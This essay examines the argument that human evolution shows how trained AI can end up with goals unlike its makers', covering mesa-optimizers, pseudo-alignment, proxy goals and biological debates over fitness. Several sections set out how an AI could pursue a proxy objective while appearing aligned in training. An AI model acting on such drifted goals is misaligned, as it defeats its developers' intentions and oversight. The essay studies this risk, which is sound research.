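# Evolution, humans and AI as a three-level chain of optimizers

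## The three levels and the argument built on them

Natural selection shaped humans, and humans now train artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm, describe this history as a chain of three optimizers. An optimizer is, loosely, a system that searches for possibilities that score well on some criterion. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves. People pursue food, love, status, knowledge and much else. A trained AI system may also come to pursue goals of its own, which may differ from those its makers intended.

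Human goals do not match what natural selection selected for, and several writers take this as evidence that a trained AI's goals will not match what people want from it. Critics reply that evolution and AI training differ too much for one to be evidence about the other. Both sides mostly use terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019).

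### Optimizers and what they produce

The 2019 definition of an optimizer is stricter than the loose one. A system counts only if it internally searches a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function (a rule for scoring options) that the system explicitly represents. The definition concerns the system's internal algorithm, so behavior alone cannot settle whether something is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably holds water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. Its designer searched among possible ways to close a bottle. Most image classifiers don't search either. Training tunes them to make few errors, but the finished network compares no options when it classifies a picture. A planning program is an optimizer because it compares possible plans, and so is a learning algorithm, because it searches through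 possible settings of a network.

If a learning algorithm produces a network that runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and the network the mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, not a smaller agent inside it. The base objective is the criterion the base optimizer uses to select among possible systems, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to select among possible outputs. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever the base optimizer found that performed well in training. After training ends, the network's choices depend on the mesa-objective alone.

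A thought experiment from the same paper shows how the two objectives can come apart. Programmers train an agent to find its way through mazes, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. The base objective is

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise.

On those mazes a different objective gives exactly the same scores:

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

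The programmers then move the agent to mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent robustly aligned if it learned to reach doors and so walks to the blue door. They call it pseudo-aligned if it learned to reach red things and walks just as skillfully to the red objects, because its objective matched the base objective only on the training data. Reaching red things is a proxy goal, meaning that it differs from the base objective but coincided with it where selection took place. "Objective drift" is a convenient name for any such difference between the objective at one level and the objective at the level below.

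### How people train a network

A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, together with the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Gradient descent is the usual way to set the weights. The programmers feed in examples, measure with a loss function how far the outputs fall from the ones they wanted, and calculate for every weight which way a small change would reduce the loss. Then they make the small change and repeat, often millions of times. In symbols, each step is

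θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for a small step size.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks for which nobody has a list of right answers. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and the learning algorithm changes the agent's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes gives the example of a network that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm takes in the pixels and outputs moves, while an outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better over time.

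Either kind of training could in principle produce a mesa-optimizer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, explains that a model that must do well on many different inputs may do better by searching for a good answer each time than by memorizing an answer for each one. This applies to next-word prediction, the first stage in training a language model, as much as to games.

### Analogy and chain

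The three levels are natural selection, human beings and trained AI. Writers use them in two ways, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish the two.

In the analogy, evolution is to humans as training is to AI. Evolution's base objective is usually taken to be inclusive genetic fitness, meaning an individual's effect on the number of copies of its genes passed on, through its own offspring and through relatives.

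| Role | In biology | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Base objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | The loss or reward that programmers specify |
| Mesa-optimizer | A human brain | A trained model that runs its own search |
| Mesa-objective | Food, sex, children, status, curiosity and more | Whatever the model's search aims at |

Humans are the middle level of the chain, since natural selection produced them and they build AI. The first link runs from natural selection to human goals, and the second runs from human intentions to the goals of trained AI. The second link has two stages, because people write a training objective and gradient descent then trains the model on it. The objective may differ from what people intend (the outer gap), and the model may pursue something other than that objective (the inner gap).

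Scott Alexander gives an everyday example of the chain in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022). Evolution gave people a sex drive, and one person served that drive by building a spreadsheet that added up the good qualities of possible partners and calculated whom to pursue. Alexander jokes that the spreadsheet, if it ever became sentient, would be a mesa-optimizer relative to its owner and a "mesa-mesa-optimizer" relative to evolution. Whether the owner's genes get passed on now depends partly on the spreadsheet's formula. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires only search, not sentience. A more important difference from AI is that the owner wrote the scoring rule and can read it, whereas nobody writes a trained network's mesa-objective.

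Most authors argue only from the first link, in which evolution produced humans. *The human's role in mesa optimization* observes that discussions of the subject usually mention just two optimizers, the training process and the trained model. This leaves out the people who set up the training. The argument from the first link doesn't depend on humans building AI, since the human case would be just as good or bad a precedent if another species had built it. The chain is a historical claim, and it is true even if gradient descent and natural selection have little in common. But the fact that a product of natural selection is now doing the training doesn't show that the second link will turn out like the first. Showing that requires either the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent or separate evidence.

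### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the argument from evolution runs as follows.

1. Natural selection is an optimizer with an objective, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced humans, who are themselves optimizers and who pursue goals of their own.
3. Those goals depart from fitness.
4. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that caused the departure.
5. So people should expect the goals of trained AI to depart from what they intend.

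Authors rarely write out all five steps. Kaj Sotala, a critic, gives the common form in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*: evolution optimized humans for fitness, humans did not end up optimizing for fitness, therefore an AI optimized for some goal X will probably not optimize for X. This version leaves the fourth step implicit, though it is the only step that connects the biology to the machines. Someone could accept the first three and still reject the conclusion. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist asserts the fourth step by admitting that gradient descent and natural selection differ but saying that the differences do not affect the lesson. A defense of the step would have to identify the features of selection that caused humans to depart from fitness and show that training shares them.

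The first three steps also have problems. Natural selection does not represent fitness anywhere, so it meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer only loosely, and Sotala denies that it optimizes for fitness. How far humans depart from fitness in the third step is also debatable. Contraception is the usual example, but most people still want children.

The fifth step also does not follow directly from the fourth. In the analogy, fitness corresponds to the training objective, so the human case could support a conclusion about AI departing from its training objective, but the argument's conclusion is about AI departing from what people intend. That follows only if the training objective captures those intentions, or if its failures to capture them do not happen to cancel the departure.

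### Where the idea came from

The idea that organisms might not serve the process that made them predates machine learning researchers' interest in it. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins described bodies as survival machines that genes build to propagate themselves, and ended by claiming that only humans can rebel against their genes. The book also introduced the word "meme" for an idea that spreads from mind to mind as a gene spreads through a population.

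Wei Dai used both thoughts in a message to the SL4 mailing list on the last day of 2003, later republished as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. Dai asked why people do not faithfully serve their genes, and what AI builders could learn from the genes' failure. Dai answered that genes had relied on two defenses, hardwired desires and philosophies absorbed in childhood. Technology made the desires easy to bypass, and after the printing press memes evolved too fast for the philosophies to hold. Dai feared that a superintelligence would find its own hardwired desires just as easy to bypass, and its makers' reasons for being friendly to humans just as silly. The one hope Dai saw was that a single AI with no others to talk to might be safe from memes. This early version already describes a chain, because people are to their genes as the AI will be to people. It had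 little influence. Dai had largely forgotten the message and thinks that others probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a series of essays in between. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which takes its title from a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, argues that a taste bud tuned to scarce sugar works the same way in a world full of ice cream, just as a screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a new kind of screw. *Thou Art Godshatter*, from the same month, is about why selection did not build creatures that care only about fitness, and calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". Both essays are about human motivation, and neither discusses AI. *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008) placed natural selection,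 human brains and self-improving AI in one historical sequence, but its subject was how fast progress might go.

The explicit link to AI design came with "optimization daemons", the subject of an article on the reference site Arbital. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the article to probably 2016. According to Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, heavy optimization of a system can turn part of it into a new optimizer, and humans are the daemons of natural selection. Human goals at first correlated well with reproduction, but the correlation became unreliable once brains began to create and share ideas and abilities grew quickly. The worry then was that an advanced AI would optimize something within itself and lose control to what emerged. One hypothetical daemon seeks something that used to correlate with the amount of free computer memory. Arbital also warns that although natural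 selection happened to produce creatures kinder than itself, this does not make a kind result likely elsewhere.

Hubinger and colleagues, whose work MIRI supported, moved the concern from an AI's internal workings to the ordinary training of neural networks. They also wanted to drop the word "daemon", which they thought misleading and too anthropomorphic. They kept evolution as an illustration. In their account, plants carry out rules that selection has already fixed, while humans search for ways to reach goals and so do things wholly new to evolution, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. In a footnote, they say they do not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny, and they call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

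An analogy helps a reader grasp an idea, whereas an existence proof shows that something can happen. This one shows that an outer process of selection has at least once produced an inner optimizer with different goals, but not how often this happens or how much the goals differ. Even so, the example has since become standard. In the encyclopedia entry *Mesa-Optimization*, Rice, Bensinger and Bloom infer that humans are mesa-optimizers of natural selection, because natural selection optimizes and produced humans, who also optimize. *Deep Learning for Physicists* calls humans the "famous example".

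### Weak and strong versions

Other writers rely on the human case much more than that footnote does. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, uses it as the "central analogy" for a forecast in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares predicts that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to work far outside the situations it was trained in, a change Soares calls the "sharp left turn", and that its good behavior will fail to carry over. Human ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they did not switch to pursuing it, and they invented condoms. Soares adds a reason to expect the same of AI. Systems can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, so their skills converge, but no comparable force draws their goals toward the ones their makers prefer. Soares grants that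 human engineers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust.

Yudkowsky goes further in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, writing that training hard on an exact and simple objective does not put that objective inside the trained system, and that this is what happened in "the only case we know about", human evolution. On Yudkowsky's figures, farming arrived some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and the break with fitness came later still, in a burst of technology that included contraception. If AI followed the same pattern, a long record of good behavior would be poor assurance about the next stage. Yudkowsky also anticipates the reply that gradient descent works differently from selection, and answers that critics who cite other evidence are citing cases in which no outer process produced a general intelligence. Like Soares, Yudkowsky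 adds a theoretical argument to the precedent. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to errors, but a goal that fits the training cases and fails elsewhere causes no errors in training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for general readers. Its chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" argues against the idea, described in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, that engineers may not need to read a model's weights if they keep selecting for friendly behavior. The chapter uses evolution as a warning. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of food. A liking for sugar and fat once led people to eat well, but the small mismatch between what they liked and what was good for them became large after they invented Oreos and Doritos. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*,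 by a critic of the book, identifies the evolution analogy as the book's primary argument that alignment by gradient descent will fail.

Sotala distinguishes two readings of such passages. In the weak version, the human case shows that a goal keeps operating after conditions change, whatever the process that created it was selecting for, so trained goals may drift by some unknown amount. In the strong version, it shows that trained goals will by default drift catastrophically, until the AI's behavior bears no resemblance to what its trainers wanted. Sotala accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one, partly because most people still pursue the things selection favored in their ancestors.

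Some defenders of the argument say the weak version is enough. A drive such as curiosity or the fear of death doesn't prescribe any particular action, so a capable mind with the same old drives can act in entirely new ways when its circumstances change. People eradicated smallpox from motives their ancestors already had, though no ancestor had a drive to eradicate diseases. This is a fair point about how much behavior can change, but concluding that the change would be disastrous takes a further premise. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* supplies one, which it treats as separate and more controversial: if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value genetic fitness, as one thing among many to trade away, the future would not be particularly good.

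One case is enough to support the weak version, because it shows that drift is possible. The strong version is about what happens by default, which one case cannot establish unless AI training shares the causes at work in human evolution.

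## Does natural selection have an objective?

The argument from evolution starts by claiming that natural selection has an objective, inclusive genetic fitness. Natural selection is just what happens when inherited differences affect how many descendants organisms leave, and nobody specified an objective for it, so the claim must be meant more loosely. It could mean that a single quantity accounts for which genes spread, or that populations or organisms end up with as much of it as possible. Biologists have disputed the second idea since the 1930s.

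### Fitness and inclusive fitness

On the simplest definition, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves to the next generation, and a genetic variant's fitness is the average over its carriers. Sotala illustrates this with light and dark peppered moths. If a light moth has 300 offspring and 1% of them survive to breed, its fitness is 3. Dark moths are harder for birds to see on sooty trees, so slightly more of their offspring survive, and their fitness is 4. If there are ten moths of each color at the start and each type breeds true, then after seven generations there are 21,870 light moths and 163,840 dark ones, and the dark share has risen from 50% to 88%.

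Counting offspring is not enough when animals help or harm their relatives, because relatives carry some of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness to account for this. The calculation starts with the offspring an individual would have had without its neighbors' help or harm, then adds its own effect on each neighbor's offspring, multiplied by their relatedness, r. Relatedness is 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling and 1/8 for a cousin. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) refines the calculation so that it removes only help or harm that differs from the population's average, since everyone gets the average.

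Hamilton's rule follows from this definition. Selection favors helping when

rb − c > 0,

where b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has and c is the number the helper gives up. Suppose a bird gives up one chick so that its full sibling can raise three more. Then rb − c = 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 1/2, and genes for helping spread. If the recipient is a half-sibling, the result is 1/4 × 3 − 1 = −1/4, and they decline. A cousin would have to gain more than eight chicks.

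Hamilton's rule gives wrong answers if anyone counts the same chick twice. Suppose a bird that helps raises one fewer chick of its own, and its full siblings raise 1.5 more. Its siblings often carry the same gene for helping, so the helper also tends to receive help, worth 1/2 × 1.5 = 0.75 chicks on average. Someone who counts both this and the help it gives (also 1/2 × 1.5 = 0.75) will calculate 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 and expect helping to spread. Hamilton's definition leaves out the help received, so the correct result is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and helping does not spread.

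In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) agree that offspring number predicts the spread of genes in a wider range of models than inclusive fitness does. But an organism's offspring number depends partly on what its neighbors do, and an organism can't maximize something outside its control. The best predictor of which genes spread is therefore different from the best candidate for what organisms seem designed to maximize. Calling inclusive fitness the base objective means choosing the second over the first without saying so.

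Inclusive fitness also becomes hard to define when benefits don't simply add up. If two hunters together catch more than twice what one catches alone, it is unclear how much of the surplus each caused. Wild and West divide the surplus equally. Levin and Grafen treat the additive version of inclusive fitness as an approximation. It works well when a new variant changes behavior on only a few occasions, because two related carriers will then rarely both change their behavior on the same occasion.

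### What Fisher's theorem shows

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which holds that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so the theorem seems to imply that populations always become fitter. Hamilton appealed to this idea when he argued that organisms maximize inclusive fitness.

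The implication is correct in a simple case. With equal numbers of light and dark moths, mean fitness is 3.5 and the variance is 0.25. One generation later, dark moths make up 4/7 of the population and mean fitness is about 3.57. The rise of 0.07 is the variance divided by the mean, a formula that *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) derives for change over a single generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes, to show that if there is no mutation and every type's fitness stays fixed, mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types remain.

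The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a population climbing a hill whose height is mean fitness. Fisher rejected this picture. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) recounts his objection that Wright treated selection as if the average condition of the species governed it.

In nature, a type's fitness often depends on how common the other types are. Sotala uses an example from a textbook, in which some plants in a population of fruiting bushes evolve trunks and spread because they shade their neighbors. But a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

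Suppose a bush among bushes leaves 10 seedlings and a tree among bushes leaves 12, while a bush among trees leaves 3 and a tree among trees leaves 6. Trees leave more seedlings than bushes in any mixture, so they take over, and mean fitness falls from 10 to 6. When half the plants are trees, a bush leaves 6.5 seedlings and a tree leaves 9, for a mean of 7.75. In the next generation, 58% of the plants are trees. This would raise the mean by 0.20 if bushes and trees still left 6.5 and 9 seedlings, but the additional trees cast more shade, so the mean falls by 0.32.

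On a reading that George Price proposed in 1972, Fisher's theorem is about the rise of 0.20. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, gives a version for a single gene that each individual carries in two copies:

Δ_F W = 2 Σ (P′ᵢ − Pᵢ) βᵢ = σ²_A / W.

W is mean fitness. Pᵢ and P′ᵢ are the frequencies of variant i in one generation and the next, βᵢ is its average effect on fitness, and σ²_A is the part of the variance in fitness that these average effects account for. The formula keeps the effects at their old values. The actual change in mean fitness uses the new ones,

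ΔW = 2 Σ (P′ᵢβ′ᵢ − Pᵢβᵢ),

and it can be negative.

Fisher attributed the leftover part to a changing environment. On his view, selection itself always increases average fitness. Birch disagrees, because selection changes the average effects of genes when it changes how common they are. In the forest, the extra shade comes from the trees' own success, so it makes little sense to credit selection with the rise in fitness but not the fall.

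Sexual reproduction can also lower mean fitness, even when neighbors don't affect it. Offspring receive a new mixture of their parents' genes, and a gene that helped in one combination may do harm in another. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls although only selection changes gene frequencies. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) concludes that variance in fitness causes change but not necessarily progress.

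### Traits that stop paying and genes that rebel

A trait can go from useful to harmful without any outside change. Sotala describes bacteria that make a toxin along with its antidote. While they are rare, the toxin kills enough competitors to outweigh the burden of making it. Once they have taken over, every survivor is immune, so strains that keep the antidote but drop the toxin grow faster. When the toxin is gone, the antidote is a needless burden too, and strains without it spread. The population is then vulnerable to the toxin, so making it becomes an advantage again. Outside changes can also reverse a trait's value. Pollution gave dark moths the advantage in English cities, and cleaner air gave it back to light ones.

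In other cases, it is unclear whose fitness the objective would refer to. A gene that gets into more than its usual half of the sperm or eggs can spread even if it harms the organism. Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* discusses flowering plants in which genes in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, prevent the plant from producing pollen. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through the seed and not the pollen, so the loss of pollen doesn't reduce the transmission of these genes. Levin and Grafen think such conflicts do little to undermine the idea of organism-level fitness, because most genes in a body benefit from the same outcomes and tend to suppress the genes that don't.

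Luck also changes gene frequencies, especially in small populations, where a variant may spread because its few carriers happened to survive a flood. Biologists call this genetic drift. It makes it riskier to infer what selection favored from human motives, since some traits may have spread by chance. But it doesn't show that selection lacks an objective, just as an unlucky choice of training examples doesn't show that a network had no loss function.

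### Is fitness the target or only a measure?

Sotala's main objection doesn't depend on mean fitness falling. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for light color. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a light gene, 48 have one light and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies breed, three-quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark copies. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the light gene goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark gene from 80 to 2,600. Fitness, measured as new copies per original copy, is 45 for the light gene and 32.5 for the dark gene, and the light gene's share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

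Mean fitness will also rise as light moths become more common. But the breeder was selecting for light moths, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeding favored them. Whatever a breeder selects for will have the highest fitness, by definition. Sotala then replaces the breeder with birds, and the arithmetic stays the same. He concludes that fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its target. The targets are particular traits, which change with circumstances.

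Sotala thinks that training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting humans for caring about their offspring, which they still do, than like optimizing them for fitness. If that is right, the human case is mildly encouraging.

A commenter on Sotala's essay accepts most of the biology but rejects the conclusion. The commenter says that calling fitness the objective is sloppy shorthand, but that the argument about AI doesn't depend on an exact definition. The commenter also disputes the essay's comparison of a breeder with birds. A breeder can choose either color and arrange for it to have high fitness, whereas in the wild the state of the trees determines which color survives. Selection switched from light moths to dark ones because dark moths had begun to survive better, so survival and reproduction explain selection both before and after the switch. Another commenter adds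 that a rule such as "grow long fur in the cold and short fur otherwise" describes a single trait that selection can favor throughout. In principle, fitness could be spelled out as an enormous list of such rules, but organisms don't carry the whole list because complexity is a disadvantage.

This seems right but incomplete. The breeder example shows that we can't identify a target from the equations of selection, but we can from the causes behind them. Dark moths would not have spread if the trees had stayed clean, whereas a breeder could have produced them on clean trees.

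The first commenter also denies that a moving target sets evolution apart from machine learning. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by competing or cooperating, so the behavior that earns reward depends on what the others have learned. The commenter's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A tactic might earn reward early in training by beating weak opponents, then stop earning it once they learn to defend against it.

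Sotala answers that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, and only its tactics changed. He thinks the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing, then for winning again. The commenter replies that winning positions always have more territory, just as successful organisms always have more descendants.

The disagreement is partly about which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of AI training. If making a toxin corresponds to a tactic and leaving more descendants than rivals corresponds to winning, then the bacteria are just like AlphaGo. The fall in mean fitness doesn't show that selection lacks an objective either. When a program plays copies of itself and there are no draws, its average win rate stays at one-half however skilled it becomes, yet its training still has an objective.

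Sotala has a better point about what the learner could acquire. He says that a constant reward pushed everything AlphaGo learned toward winning, and that AlphaGo could represent a winning position from the start. Evolution gave humans many motives, some more closely tied to having descendants than others. The commenter suspects that AlphaGo is also mostly a collection of separate habits for different situations. Sotala expects the same, but says that training shaped those habits in a consistent direction. Neither of them offers evidence from inside AlphaGo.

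### Do organisms act as if they maximize fitness?

Biologists have a similar dispute about whether animals act to maximize their fitness. Textbooks on animal behavior often assume that they do, while most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. Birch distinguishes claims about a population's average fitness from claims about individuals. Each tree in the crowded forest leaves 6 seedlings and would leave only 3 if it alone were a bush. So each tree is doing the best it can given its neighbors, even though they would all leave more seedlings if they were all bushes.

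Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has tried to prove the claim about individuals in a research program called Formal Darwinism. Grafen combines the Price equation with a tool from economics, in which an agent picks the option that maximizes some quantity. Two conditions connect them. There is "scope for selection" if the average of some inherited score, real or hypothetical, would change in the next generation, as it would if organisms differed in fitness. There is "potential for positive selection" if some available trait would do better than the existing ones. Grafen proved that all organisms are acting optimally exactly when neither condition holds. The proof assumes that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair, that all organisms face the same problem and that a trait's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. A later version covers social behavior, with inclusive fitness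 as the quantity to maximize.

Birch accepts the proof but doubts that it shows selection leads organisms to maximize fitness, because Grafen's conditions don't describe a population at equilibrium. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, and two copies cause a serious anemia. Where malaria is common, selection holds the gene at a stable frequency, but many people have two copies or none instead of the best combination, which is one copy. Conversely, if everyone had one copy, all would be optimal and selection would have nothing to act on, but this wouldn't last because about half of their children would have two copies or none. Grafen himself had drawn attention to such cases.

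New mutations may eventually get around a genetic obstacle like this one if the environment stays the same for long enough. Birch therefore recommends looking for principles of maximization that hold under stated conditions, and then checking whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. Levin and Grafen have since accepted Birch's compromise, which is that nobody has a fully general proof that organisms maximize inclusive fitness, but the idea is still the best way to organize the study of social behavior. In *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* (2021), they extend the idea to some models in which earlier authors had looked for such maximization without finding it.

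In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of talking about evolution. Biologists treat an organism as an agent when they say a cactus uses its spines to protect itself. People treat selection as an agent when they describe "mother nature" as choosing the best traits, an example from Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*. Okasha thinks the first is often justified, provided the organism's traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its fitness, but that the second tends to cause confusion. Gardner (2019) replies that biologists should judge talk of agents by whether it helps them make testable predictions, not by whether it is philosophically tidy.

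Okasha's distinction matters for the argument about AI because calling fitness the objective of natural selection treats selection as the agent. This suggests that evolution wanted something from humans and failed to get it. The claim that organisms act as if they maximize fitness does not suggest this. It describes only behavior, so it can apply to a cactus, which wants nothing. Biologists can therefore say that human ancestors behaved roughly as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness, and AI researchers can say that those ancestors never wanted fitness, without contradicting each other.

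### Which steps need a stable objective

Inherited differences in motivation affected how many descendants people left. That was enough for natural selection to produce humans with goals, whether or not selection had an objective of its own.

The next step, that human goals depart from fitness, can be a modest or an ambitious claim. The modest claim is that selection favored certain drives because of their effects, and that people kept the drives after the effects changed. This claim can hold even if selection favored different traits at different times, and the weak version of the argument needs nothing more. The ambitious claim is that evolution selected humans by one constant criterion for a very long time, yet they did not come to care about it. Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* is of this kind, since it describes fitness as an exact and simple objective.

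Roughly, natural selection favored leaving more copies of one's genes than rivals did, but the biology doesn't support treating this as an exact, unchanging objective. The quantity is hard to define exactly when benefits aren't additive, and the traits that increased it kept changing. We therefore can't infer from the human case what happens when an AI is trained on an exact, unchanging objective.

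Sotala's optimism doesn't follow either. In the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, the base objective was exact and never changed during training, yet the agent could still learn to seek red things instead of doors.

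## Why evolved minds pursue goals other than fitness

The second step of the argument from evolution is that natural selection produced humans, who are optimizers with their own goals. Fixed reflexes need fewer resources than a brain that plans, so it isn't obvious why selection would favor planning at all. It also isn't obvious why people plan for food, sex and status instead of fitness.

### Why selection would favor a brain that searches

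Hubinger and colleagues explain planning with a toy model that covers both evolution and machine learning. They measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining options, so three bits select one policy (a rule for how to act) from eight. The base optimizer has P bits, which it can use to tune fixed behavior or to build a system that does x bits of its own searching whenever it faces a situation. Building that system takes f(x) bits, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning.

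Now suppose that the world contains N different situations and that each calls for different behavior. The tuning has to cover all N of them, but the system can put its whole search into the situation it is actually in. The total optimization per situation is therefore

(P − f(x))/N + x,

and the base optimizer picks the x that makes this largest.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f. If P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best x is N/2, until x reaches 10 and uses up the whole budget.

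| Situations (N) | Best x | Tuning per situation | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Search adds almost nothing with two situations but makes the total ten times as large with a hundred. The choice of x² is arbitrary, but other cost functions give the same trend because, unlike a bit of search, a bit of tuning is worth less per situation as N grows.

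The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that no behavior is useful in more than one situation. If backing away from snakes helps in a thousand situations, selection has to find that rule only once, so fixed rules cover more situations than the model implies. N is also vague, since one can divide the world into situations as finely as one likes. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of their simplifying assumptions are questionable.

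A general search procedure for getting through any maze can take less space to describe than a list of every turn in a long maze, so a base optimizer that favors short descriptions might find the procedure even if it trains on only one maze. But natural selection and gradient descent both work by small improvements, so neither will reach a search procedure, however useful, if the half-built versions do worse than having none.

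In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins gave speed as another reason for brains. Genes affect the body by controlling protein synthesis, which can take months, far too long for an animal that has just seen a predator. LitCharts' study guide to *The Selfish Gene* summarizes his comparison with the Andromedans, aliens who live too far away to steer events on Earth by exchanging messages. Genes have the same problem, and brains solve it. Dawkins wrote that "Genes are the primary policy-makers; brains are the executives," a line quoted in Bibliomania's *The Selfish Gene*.

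People search through options, as when they compare routes to work. It is less clear whether they meet the strict 2019 definition of an optimizer, which also requires an explicitly represented rule for scoring the options. Hubinger and colleagues refer to the objective function stored in the human brain, which assumes that the brain has one. Hunger, fear and affection may instead compete without any single score. The argument from evolution doesn't need a single score, though, as long as people choose means to ends other than fitness.

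### Why the ends are proxies

The toy model doesn't specify what a brain searches for. In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) considers the most direct design, in which an organism works out how every possible action would affect its reproductive success and picks the best one. He thinks this would be absurdly demanding for any nervous system.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child whose goal is reproductive fitness. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to realize that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who simply dislikes pain doesn't need this reasoning. They describe proxy goals as precomputation. Evolution, the base optimizer, has already found goals that tend to help, such as avoiding pain, eating and having friends, so the brain can spend its effort on how to achieve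 them. Even an imperfect proxy can do better than the real objective if it frees enough effort for planning. But the link between proxy and objective has to stay fairly stable, or pursuing the proxy will no longer serve the objective.

A further reason is what Hubinger and colleagues call an information funnel. Selection changes DNA, and DNA specifies the brain only indirectly, so there is pressure to keep inborn equipment simple. Hunger and pain can have short specifications because they concern things the body senses directly. Early humans could not observe genes. To care about spreading them, they would have needed an inborn concept of DNA and an inborn account of what affects its transmission, with no help from experience. (Whether deep learning has a similar funnel is a separate question.)

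This explains why nobody is born wanting more copies of their genes, but it doesn't explain why people aren't born wanting as many descendants as possible, since children and grandchildren, unlike genes, are visible.

Evolved minds may pursue goals other than fitness partly because those goals led to the same behavior as pursuing fitness would have, so selection could not favor one over the other. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent in a room where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does. The base objective rewards light. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can, so a base optimizer that selects only on behavior cannot favor either. The timing of the reward could separate the two goals, since it arrives with the light and not with the press, but selecting on behavior alone doesn't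 use that evidence. Similarly, before contraception, a desire for sex and a desire for babies would often have led to the same births.

If selection favored neither proxies nor the real objective, it might still have produced minds that pursue the real one. Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect a proxy instead. First, many objectives fit the training environment but only one is correct, and some of the others will probably be simpler. Second, proxies are useful earlier. An animal that understands how to get food benefits immediately, whereas understanding how food leads to descendants doesn't help an animal that can't yet get food. A process of small improvements would therefore tend to lead first to competent pursuit of proxies. The real objective might come later, so this reasoning doesn't show that a system will keep its proxies forever.

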